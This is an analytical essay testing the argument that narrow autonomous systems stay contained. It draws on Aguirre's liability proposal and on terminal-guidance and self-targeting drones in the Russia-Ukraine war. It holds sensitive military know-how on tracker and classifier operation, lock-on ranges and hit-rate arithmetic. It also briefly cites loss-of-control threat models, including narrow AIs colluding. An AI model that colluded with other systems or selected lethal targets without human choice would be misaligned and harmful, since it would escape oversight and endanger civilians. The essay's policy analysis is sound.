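# Autonomous drones, targeting software and AI-run cyber intrusions since 2022 as evidence on whether narrow autonomy stays contained

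## The claim that narrow autonomy has stayed contained

A narrow autonomous system is a machine or program that does one task, or a few related tasks, without a person directing or approving each step. Examples range from robotic lawn mowers to self-driving cars. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would treat such systems more leniently than AI that can do almost any task. One argument for this leniency is that narrow autonomous systems have been in use for years and their failures have stayed contained.

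Since 2022 the relevant experience has grown to include drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, software that the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza to propose targets, and cyber intrusions in which AI agents did most of the work. (An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions by itself.) These cases test the argument much harder than lawn mowers do if they are the right kind of case, which depends on what "narrow", "autonomous" and "contained" mean.

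### Three properties and a liability rule

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (version of March 5, 2025) sets out a lenient rule of this sort in detail. Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote the essay mainly to persuade governments to keep companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He takes the initials to stand instead for "autonomous general intelligence" and splits the idea into three properties.

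Autonomy is independence of action. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is breadth of scope, including the ability to learn new tasks and to do tasks the system was not specifically trained for. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, and a system is strong in it if it matches a human expert at whatever the system does best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is strong in intelligence but weak in generality. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is general, but in this classification it is neither autonomous nor expert. Self-driving cars are autonomous but not general.

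Aguirre ties legal liability to the combination. Under ordinary fault-based liability, an injured person has to show that someone was at fault. Strict liability removes that requirement, so that the developer answers for the harm even if it took every care; the law already applies this standard to people who transport explosives or keep wild animals. He would extend it to AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. All the companies behind such a system would be liable together and would have to divide the bill among themselves, and executives would face personal liability for gross negligence or willful misconduct. (How far any of this could reach an army is a separate matter.)

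A developer faces only ordinary liability, rather than the strict standard, if its system qualifies for a safe harbor, a legal exemption for systems that meet stated conditions. A system qualifies if it is "weak" (roughly, below expert level at its intended tasks), "narrow" (specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks) or "passive" (barely able to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification). It can also qualify if it uses little computing power or has strong guarantees of safety and control. The developer must write a safety case, a documented argument that the system deserves the exemption, and an agency or accredited auditor must approve it. For the computing power exemption, credible estimates are enough.

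The essay's example of a narrow autonomous system is the self-driving car, which would remain under considerable existing regulation but would not be subject to the enhanced liability.

The leniency is therefore smaller than it first sounds, and the tiers of regulation that Aguirre proposes alongside the liability rule reduce it further. A system strong in just one property might need a safety case before deployment, depending on its risk and use. The developer of a system strong in two must register with a national authority before training, then bound the risk of major harm in a safety case and submit to independent audits. A car that drove better than any expert would presumably fall into this second group, since it would be both autonomous and highly intelligent at driving. Its maker would keep the liability safe harbor but still have to meet these requirements.

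He also warns that systems with two of the properties carry "higher risk" and will take major efforts to manage. He writes that a tool is not inherently safe, merely not inherently unsafe, like a chainsaw as opposed to a pet tiger. Pushing hard on one property also tends to raise the others, and he particularly worries that someone could easily make a very general and capable system autonomous. Narrow systems might gain other properties in a similar way if their makers improve them by building on more general models.

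Aguirre's most important qualification for weapons is in a footnote, which says that an AI system with expert knowledge of virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Such a system lacks two of the three properties, so a simple count would place it near the bottom, but its subject of expertise moves it up. The same reasoning seems to apply to a system whose only task is to find or kill people. The essay's chapter on tools, which also appears online as Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, lists life-and-death decisions among those where automation is likely to violate moral or legal precepts, and describes current AI as not trustworthy or secure enough for weaponry.

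### The argument from experience

None of this rests on a track record. Aguirre's reason for trusting narrow systems more is that their scope is predictable: a top chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. That is a claim about design. The argument from experience is a different one, and he does not make it in the essay. Reconstructed as premises, it runs:

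1. Narrow autonomous systems are already in wide use.
2. When they have failed, the failures have stayed contained.
3. The failures stayed contained because the systems are narrow.
4. More capable narrow systems will therefore stay contained too.

A defender of the safe harbor would naturally make this argument. A legislator deciding how much liability to place on the makers of self-driving cars will want to know how the cars have behaved so far. Aguirre's own position also allows for evidence from experience, since he wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees that limit their scope of action. By a guarantee he means a stated probability that something will happen and a reason to believe it, and an operating record is one possible reason.

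The closest published arguments still rest on system design rather than track record. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) adopt the three properties and credit them to Aguirre's essay. They describe AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower as easy to control, and they judge that a future self-driving car better than any human driver would pose "negligible loss-of-control risk due to low generality". This is close to premises 3 and 4, but the car is hypothetical and so has no record. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is also only one way for things to go wrong. They also point out that a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers might be unsafe among other self-driving cars. If so, a good record in one setting is weak evidence about another, which weakens the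 inference from premise 2 to premise 4.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of three properties: the range of actions open to a system, its tendency to pursue goals, and its intelligence. It argues that removing any one should be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. On that basis, narrow agents, such as those for driving, "might be operated safely" if their limited capabilities keep the risk small enough. The paper adds that narrow AIs could collude with one another. Its support for the claim is also conditional, and is also based on how the systems work, not how they have performed.

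Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes narrow AI used in a vast range of products and services, in fields such as medicine, advertising and banking, and mentions military uses. Much of this AI only advises, though. A program that flags a suspicious scan for a radiologist is narrow but not autonomous, so its good record is no evidence about machines that act alone. Premise 1 needs evidence from autonomous systems, which are a much smaller set than narrow AI as a whole.

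Premise 2 is open to some doubt even without evidence from the battlefield. According to the same report, narrow AI can pose significant risks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, is generally favorable to narrow systems. A system with a single task produces a bounded output, such as a risk score, which makes it fairly easy to specify where the automated judgment ends and human responsibility begins. Yet the paper concedes that the record of narrow AI in criminal justice disproves any guarantee of safety.

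It also suggests that narrow AI has been tractable partly because narrow systems have been slow, expensive and technically demanding to build, so there have been few enough of them for regulators and auditors to keep up. This ought to worry supporters of premise 3. If that is right, containment has depended partly on high costs, and it would lose that support once narrow systems became cheap.

Others would say the danger lies in autonomy itself. According to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), safety concerns grow as people cede control to a system, partly because operations that look safe individually can be harmful in combination. This counts against premise 3, though perhaps not heavily, because the paper is largely about agents that interact with many other systems. A machine with one job and few connections has fewer opportunities for such combinations.

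The remaining step is from the first three premises to premise 4. Suppose the first three are true of lawn mowers. A mower that strays does little damage because it is small and slow and has short blades. Most of those reasons no longer apply if an equally narrow program controls a combine harvester. Experience with weak systems carries over to strong ones only if narrowness was what limited the damage, and a record of harmless failures cannot by itself show that it was.

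Developers could also pass off general systems as narrow ones. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a world that restricts AGI but lets narrow AI operate freely, where some people secretly run AGI systems labeled as narrow. The scenario is speculative and is not evidence that this has happened. But a law that favors narrow AI gives developers a reason to claim their systems are narrow, and requiring an approved safety case helps only to the extent that the approver can check it.

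### Four senses of "contained"

The word "contained" carries much of the weight in premises 2 and 4, and it has at least four meanings.

A system may be contained in the sense that it keeps to its task. The standard example is a chess program, which may play badly, for instance after a faulty update, but still only plays chess.

A narrow system may also be contained in the sense that its harm is limited. A robotic mower that crosses the edge of the lawn and shreds a flower bed has gone beyond its task, but it has damaged only a few plants.

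A third meaning is that people can stop the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. An escalator's red stop button, for example, only helps if someone notices a trapped shoelace, decides to act and reaches the button before the lace runs out.

In the last sense, a technology, rather than a single machine, is contained if it does not spread to people who should not have it. Banknote printing is contained in this sense because the special paper and presses are hard to get, while a recipe printed in a newspaper is not. Software is like the recipe because, as Aguirre observes, it costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily.

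A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A trading bot that does nothing but trade keeps to its task, but it may still ruin its owner within hours. A chainsaw stops when the user releases the trigger, but anyone can buy one. A landmine performs a single task without an operator, but the people who laid it may have no way to disable it for years afterward.

A car that stays on task usually does little harm, but a weapon that stays on task destroys things and kills people. For weapons, containment in the second sense therefore has to mean avoiding harm to the wrong people and harm on a larger scale than anyone intended. A defender of premise 2 who cites a weapon's reliability has shown containment only in the first sense.

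### In, on and out of the loop

The third sense, whether people can stop a system, depends on their role in its operation. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each consequential action, as when a banking app prepares a payment and waits for a tap. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in, as when a driver uses cruise control with a foot near the brake. A human is *out of the loop* if the system acts with nobody in a position to intervene, as when a robotic mower runs while its owners are on holiday.

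These are points on a scale. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on halting AI agents, describes a range from tools that only propose an action for a human to approve (human in the loop) to systems that run continuously unless a human overrides them (human on the loop). Systems that hand control back when they meet something unexpected fall somewhere in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a scale that extends to full autonomy, where a system performs all tasks without oversight. However, its lowest level is a system that can do a single automated task, so the scale mixes freedom from supervision with breadth of tasks. The holiday mower would seem to belong at the bottom, even though nobody is watching it. For narrow systems, it is better to separate the two and use "autonomy" only for how far a system acts without a person directing or approving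 each step.

Having a person in the loop can also be a formality. Aguirre asks at what point the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". Someone who approves every proposal within seconds is in the loop on paper, but whether they control anything depends on how much time and information they have and whether they are willing to refuse.

A case is direct evidence for or against the argument from experience only if the system involved is both narrow and autonomous. To bear on premise 4, the system should also be highly capable. None of the three bodies of evidence clearly meets these conditions.

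| Body of evidence | Is the system narrow? | Is it autonomous? | Is it highly capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war | Does the software do anything besides find and hit targets? | Who picks the target, and can anyone call off the attack? | Does it fly and strike as well as a trained pilot? |
| Target-generation software in Gaza | Is proposing targets a single task? | How much does the approving person really decide? | How often is it right, compared with human analysts? |
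| Cyber intrusions by AI agents | Is a general model narrow when someone gives it one job? | Which steps did people direct or approve? | Does it match a skilled human intruder? |

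## Drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen

The typical attack drone of the Russia-Ukraine war is a small quadcopter carrying a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot some kilometers away watches the camera feed and steers the drone by radio until it hits something. Soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone, and the basic version has no autonomy. Since about 2023, Russian and Ukrainian developers have been adding software that controls the last stretch of the flight, which is known as terminal guidance or last-mile autonomy. A person still finds and marks the target, and the software then flies the drone into it.

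### How jamming led to autonomy

A remotely piloted drone tends to lose its radio link near the target, where the pilot needs it most. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* in March 2025 after interviewing dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The report describes portable Russian jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 meters of valuable equipment. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about ten seconds to cross 300 meters, and the pilot can't steer it during that time. Hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jammers can also cut the link.

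Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds. A truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 meters in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left.

Software on board the drone avoids both problems because it needs no link. Another solution is for the drone to trail a fiber-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which lets a person steer until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), both armies ran into trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to scaling up fiber-optic drones instead. So the armies at first wanted to get the drone to its target, not to replace the pilot's judgment.

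The other motive is saving labor, which matters to an army that is short of people. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

### From marking the target to impact

The VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, according to the manufacturers CSIS spoke to. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. The pilot flies the drone toward the target area by hand while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the interference gets too strong, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

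When the drone is near the target, the pilot searches the picture, part of which appears enlarged in a corner of the screen. After confirming a target by eye, the pilot activates the lock, and the software takes control.

Guidance software of this kind stores an image of the marked target. In each new camera frame, a tracker searches for the patch that best matches the stored image, usually near the target's position in the previous frame. The steering error is the distance between that patch and the point the drone is heading for. The flight controller changes the motor speeds to reduce this error, and the cycle repeats until impact.

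With a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the vehicle moves. With the VGI-9, a pilot who still has a link can nudge the drone toward a thinly armored part of a tank, but the attack does not depend on that input.

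In *Without GPS and constant communication*, military analyst Oleksii Hetman tells the Ukrainian news agency UNN that this kind of military AI is a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match. It does not understand the situation. A tracker alone does not even check whether the patch of the image it follows is a tank or a tractor, because the pilot has already decided that.

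How well a tracker can follow a target depends heavily on how many pixels the target fills. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide. A vehicle 6 meters long, seen side-on from distance *d* in meters, then covers about 320 × 6 / *d* pixels. At 100 meters that is 19 pixels, enough for a rough shape, but at 500 meters it is about 4. A camera with three times the resolution would give about 12. This is one reason adding terminal guidance often means replacing a drone's cheap analog camera with a digital one. The pixel count also limits how early the pilot can lock on, which is a problem because the pilot has to do so before the jamming starts.

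### Who selects the target

Under the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, a drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon if a person selects its target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, sensor readings that match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, trigger the strike. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Even a simple weapon such as a landmine meets this definition. The ICRC states that autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

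American policy draws the line in nearly the same place in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Fire-and-forget missiles are one example of a semi-autonomous weapon, and an FPV drone whose pilot has put a red square around a truck also fits the definition.

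Senior Pentagon officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts weapons labelled semi-autonomous from this review. The directive does not bind Ukraine, which according to CSIS has no formal definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons. Ukrainian sources often call a drone autonomous when they mean only that it is unmanned or has a basic automatic function. In Washington too, Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

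Neither definition covers how long the software flies the drone alone, which matters for control. A person is in the loop until the software locks onto the target. After that, if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the drone back. At 100 km/h, a lock from 500 meters means 18 seconds of flight. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software locks on from 1 km away and can operate autonomously up to 3 km away. At the same speed, 3 km takes nearly two minutes, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside a tank. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target, but the longer the drone flies alone, the less the pilot's decision reflects what is there at impact.

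### Hit rates and prices

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. The estimate is based on interviews, some of them with companies that sell the technology, but the difference is large enough that there would still be an improvement even if the figures were off by a good deal. Ukraine did not hold a large test under uniform conditions until September 2026.

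The baseline also depends on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. On those figures, the software would mainly make up for missing skill, multiplying an ordinary pilot's hit rate by about five or more and an expert's by between 1.4 and 2.7.

These percentages translate into numbers of drones. Let *p* be the chance that one drone hits and *N* the average number a crew must launch to get a hit. The crew always launches one. With probability 1 − *p* it misses, and the crew is back where it started, so

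*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*.

A hit takes 5 to 10 drones on average at hit rates of 10 to 20 percent, and about 1.3 to 1.4 at rates of 70 to 80 percent. This fits well with CSIS's own count, in which the number of drones per target falls from eight or nine to one or two. Eight or nine drones per hit correspond to a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, close to what the frontline operators reported.

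The formula assumes that every launch has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the drone before it. In practice, whatever defeated one drone is often still there for the next. Suppose the software hits 90 percent of the time against four targets in five, but only 20 percent of the time against the fifth, which is well camouflaged. The average hit rate across targets is 76 percent, so the formula predicts 1.3 drones per target. The correct average is 1.9 (0.8/0.9 + 0.2/0.2), because the camouflaged target takes five drones on average. That is still within "one or two", but near the top. A tank may also survive a hit with damage, because the drones strike within what operators call a reasonable radius.

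Sources differ on the price and the claimed gains. CSIS, which interviewed The Fourth Law's founder, puts the company's module at around $50 to $100. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reports the company's claims that its TFL-1 module starts at $150, adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, and makes hit rates two to five times higher. These are a seller's figures, and the two prices may refer to different versions. The claimed gain is also more modest than CSIS's range, which implies at least a 3.5-fold increase (from 20 to 70 percent).

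If the module adds 20 percent to a drone's cost and only doubles the hit rate, the bottom of the seller's range, the cost per hit still falls by 40 percent. An army would be better off without the module only if it performed far worse than advertised.

Adoption began slowly. In 2024, according to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all types that the country built that year.

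### Slipped locks and a slow start

Russia put machine vision on its Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. The Lancet-3 is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before it dives on a target. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which one locks onto an armored vehicle, then veers away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Other footage showed successful strikes on artillery and rocket launchers, though none on camouflaged targets. Western experts doubted at the time that the drone could recognize objects reliably.

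A tracker can fail in this way even when the drone flies correctly. If dust, a shadow or a change of angle makes something else match the stored image better than the target does, the software steers toward the new match just as accurately. The drone is still doing its task in the sense that it is following the best match in the image, but that match is no longer what the pilot chose. In this case the wrong object was rubbish on a battlefield, but the tracker did nothing to ensure that it would be something harmless.

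Ukrainian developers also had difficulties. In the summer of 2024, the head of one drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms. He added that Russia was jamming along the front line rather than near targets, which made it hard to stay connected to drones at launch. Terminal guidance does not help if a drone never gets within sight of a target. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, another developer called the technology "raw". It worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but quadcopters struggled to get close enough and had trouble following moving targets. Their cameras could not recognize anything at 500 meters, which roughly matches the pixel arithmetic above.

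The Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. Its category includes swarms and drones that find targets unaided, as well as terminal guidance, so the conclusion doesn't rule out that simple target locks were fairly common. But the problems it reports mostly concern these simple locks. Russian developers had announced serial production of the Tyuvik, another drone with target homing, only a few weeks earlier.

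### What changed by late 2026

Sixteen months later, that assessment is out of date, at least for terminal guidance. Both sides now use terminal guidance routinely, according to Hindustan Times. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. If both Axe and the Institute for the Study of War are right, most of the growth in its use on FPV drones came after the middle of 2025.

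Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in September 2026, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that successful strikes using AI guidance had grown tenfold since the beginning of the year. The ministry gave no starting number, so the increase could be from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. Successful strikes also rise when armies launch more drones, so the increase doesn't show how much the drones themselves improved. The ministry and Brave1, the government's defense innovation cluster, are now trying to spread the technology as widely as possible through the armed forces.

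The same announcement describes a test that seems to address the complaints of 2025. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Seven companies took part, and six achieved the required two hits in three attempts.

This is good evidence that the technology can now hit moving vehicles at that distance, but weaker evidence of its reliability. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 75 percent of the time would pass 84 percent of the time. The published conditions also do not mention jamming, decoys or anyone shooting back, so the hit rate in the test is probably an upper limit on the hit rate at the front.

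The market for AI drones has also grown. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that the state's online marketplace for defense technology offers 46 AI products, including modules for target recognition and automatic guidance.

The longer-range drones are harder to classify. Ukraine's "middle strike" drones attack supply routes and depots up to 200 km behind the front. In the defense ministry's description, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map. Software then takes over, locates the drone by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, recognizes military equipment, marks it and puts the drone into a dive. If the operator has chosen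 only the square, the software is choosing the target, which goes beyond terminal guidance. Some of the growth since January may therefore come from drones that leave fewer decisions to a person than the phrase "AI guidance" suggests.

A drone can have a long range and still rely on a person to finish the attack. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS reported in 2025 that its operators still made the final approach mostly by hand. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away. With an FPV drone that has a target lock, by contrast, a person flies the drone toward the target and the drone makes the final approach itself.

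Interceptors destroy other drones by ramming them or exploding beside them. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* reports in September 2026 that interceptors sent against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, increasingly rely on automatic guidance. The operator locks onto the target, and the interceptor flies to it despite bad weather, jamming or pilot error. UNN's *Covering up to 25 km and hitting targets* reports that Ukraine's military has received twice as many interceptors since the start of 2026 as in all of 2025, though this figure includes those without AI guidance.

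Locking onto the wrong object is less dangerous here, because an object flying over a Ukrainian city at night is much more likely to be a weapon than a vehicle on a road is. The American directive makes a similar distinction. It exempts from senior review even some weapons that select their own targets, provided that an operator supervises them and they defend a staffed installation by intercepting threats such as incoming missiles.

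An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that human pilots could spot, even though the AI had been trained on a lot of footage of Russian equipment such as tanks. Russian crews have also begun painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse recognition models. The stripes are presumably less effective against a tracker that follows whatever patch of the image a pilot has marked, which is another reason to keep a person choosing the target.

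### Wide use of a small amount of autonomy

Terminal guidance supports premise 1 of the argument from experience, that narrow autonomous systems are already in wide use, but only in a weak sense. The function is very narrow and runs without a pilot, and both armies rely on it. It may also be highly capable, because a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent would beat the 30 to 50 percent of skilled pilots. But the software makes hardly any choices. A person decides what to attack and when, and the software then guides the drone on its own for between a few seconds and a couple of minutes.

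It is less clear whether these drones are strongly autonomous by Aguirre's definition, which also includes any system that someone could easily make strongly autonomous. A drone with terminal guidance and a drone that selects its own target can share an airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its plans start with last-mile guidance and move on to automatic targeting, which was already in testing in 2025. That step is easier if the buyer will accept wrong targets more often.

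The record of these drones is hard to use as evidence for premise 2, that failures have stayed contained, because a person chooses the target and the software only finishes the attack. Whether the drones have killed the wrong people depends mainly on what their pilots marked, so such deaths, or their absence, are weak evidence about narrow software. The software's own failures are misses and slipped locks like the Lancet's. If CSIS's estimate is right, 20 to 30 percent of attacks still fail, and a hit rate doesn't show where the failed drones come down.

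## Drones that choose their own targets

A drone with terminal guidance follows a patch of the image that a pilot has marked. A self-targeting drone's software instead searches the camera picture for anything in a category such as "truck" or "fuel tank" and attacks a match that no person has seen. Such drones are a better test of the argument from experience because they are narrow but make the choice that a pilot used to make. The evidence about them is more limited, though. Much of it consists of claims by officials and manufacturers, and the most detailed account concerns a single strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

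### From a marked target to a category

The extra component is a classifier, a program that labels the objects in a picture. Developers train it on thousands of images until it can recognize a category. In the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples.

In flight, the software typically outlines the objects in each camera frame and gives each a label and a confidence score. If an object's label is on the list of things to attack and its score is above a threshold, the software selects it as a target. The tracker and flight controller can then work just as they do after a pilot has marked a target. Developers can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the drone will then miss more real targets.

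A classifier trained on trucks detects only whether something is a truck, while a pilot who marks one as a target can also judge whose it is and who is standing next to it.

People still decide where the drone searches, which categories it attacks and when it takes off. The choice of area matters a great deal. Suppose an area holds *n* real targets and *m* other objects. The software recognizes a real target with probability *r* and mistakes another object for a target with probability *f*. On average it finds *rn* true matches and *fm* false ones, so the share of false matches is

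*fm* / (*rn* + *fm*).

Suppose the software targets fuel trucks, with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02. At a military depot with 40 fuel trucks and 10 other vehicles, it makes on average 36 true matches and 0.2 false ones, so about one match in 180 is wrong. In a town with 2 fuel trucks and 300 other vehicles, the same software makes 1.8 true matches and 6 false ones, so more than three quarters are wrong. Civilian fuel trucks, such as one delivering to a gas station, count as true matches in this formula.

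Weapons that search an area chosen by their operators predate the current drones. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, describes the Brimstone missile in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*. Brimstone, which Britain is believed to have supplied to Ukraine, can find and destroy tanks or other vehicles inside a grid assigned by its operators. Bronk considered it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war up to that time.

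Camera resolution also limits small drones to searching a small area. CSIS reported in 2025 that target recognition ranges had grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. At 1 km, the 640-pixel camera from the earlier example would show a 6-meter vehicle as about 2 pixels, far too few to recognize it. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 30-degree view would show the vehicle as roughly 20 pixels, but its view at that distance is only about 540 meters wide. The operator therefore has to send the drone fairly close to the target.

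CSIS notes that developers must also keep giving classifiers new battlefield data as the enemy changes its disguises. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target and to adapt or retrain the model for new surroundings.

Aguirre trusts narrow systems because their scope is predictable. That is partly true of a self-targeting drone, since its developers know which categories of target are on its list. But a classifier learns its rules from training images, so, as Kramer points out, nobody can fully predict what it will do. The developers know that the drone will attack whatever its software classifies as a fuel tank, but they can't list in advance everything that it will classify that way.

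### Russian drones with a computer on board

Since 2025 Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer, in downed Russian weapons. It can run a classifier, a tracker or a navigation program, so finding the computer doesn't show which of these the drone was using.

The V2U, a fixed-wing loitering munition, is an early example. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found its Nvidia module on a Chinese circuit board. The article dates the drone's first combat use to February 2025. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists other parts, including a Sony light sensor and an Intel wireless adapter. The adapter shows that the drone carried some radio hardware, but not what the hardware was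 for or what range it had.

The Ukrainian agency concluded that the V2U navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain, so it relies less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. IBTimes Australia says the module also lets the drone select targets. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian translation of the Times investigation, cites Ukrainian air defense experts who say that tests of self-targeting on the V2U began a few months before May 2026. Some of those tests involved only last-mile targeting. If that date and the date of the V2U's first combat use are both right, the drone flew in combat for about a year before Russia tested self-targeting on it.

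The MS001 is an upgraded version of the long-range Shahed. Ukrainian air defenses intercepted one in the Sumy region, and it also had a Jetson Orin module. According to TechStory, Major General Vladyslav Klochkov claims that the MS001 scans its surroundings, analyzes targets and strikes without any outside input, and he calls it "a digital predator". If he is right, the drone chooses its targets entirely on its own, but the presence of the module isn't enough to confirm this.

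United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reported that another Shahed, which came down in June 2025, carried a Jetson Orin computer and what the outlet called an AI module. This hardware does not establish that the drone chose its own targets. The analyst Serhii Flesh, who published photographs of the wreck, thought a person could guide the drone remotely, and from even farther away if Russia flew signal relays over Ukraine.

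The other drone was a Russian-built Shahed with a similar module. United24 Media reported only that the system was "believed" to allow target recognition and terminal guidance. Investigators also found a video encoder that converts the camera feed to high definition, a possible sign that the drone was sending live pictures to an operator, who might also have been choosing the target.

### Ukrainian tests

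The earliest reported killing by self-targeting drones in this war was by Ukrainian drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarizes a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed a battlefield test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew toward the front and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and still treats the account as unconfirmed.

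If the claim is accurate, the soldiers were killed two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, and with less human direction. An order to destroy everything hardly limits the drones to a category of target, so only the area and the time of launch would have protected anyone else. A front line in the middle of a battle may contain few civilians. But the claim comes from a company that makes drones, and one test is little evidence of how the same drones would behave elsewhere.

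Other Ukrainian claims involve stationary targets. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which draws on New York Times reporting, cites the founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone as saying that its software lets drones search for static objects such as an oil tank and hit them without human control. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as Ukraine's defense minister, told the Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months. He said it had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians. His statement is good evidence that the tests took place, because he had little reason to invent them. It is much weaker evidence that no civilians died, because the ministry he had led was responsible for the weapon and Ukraine does not control the territory it struck.

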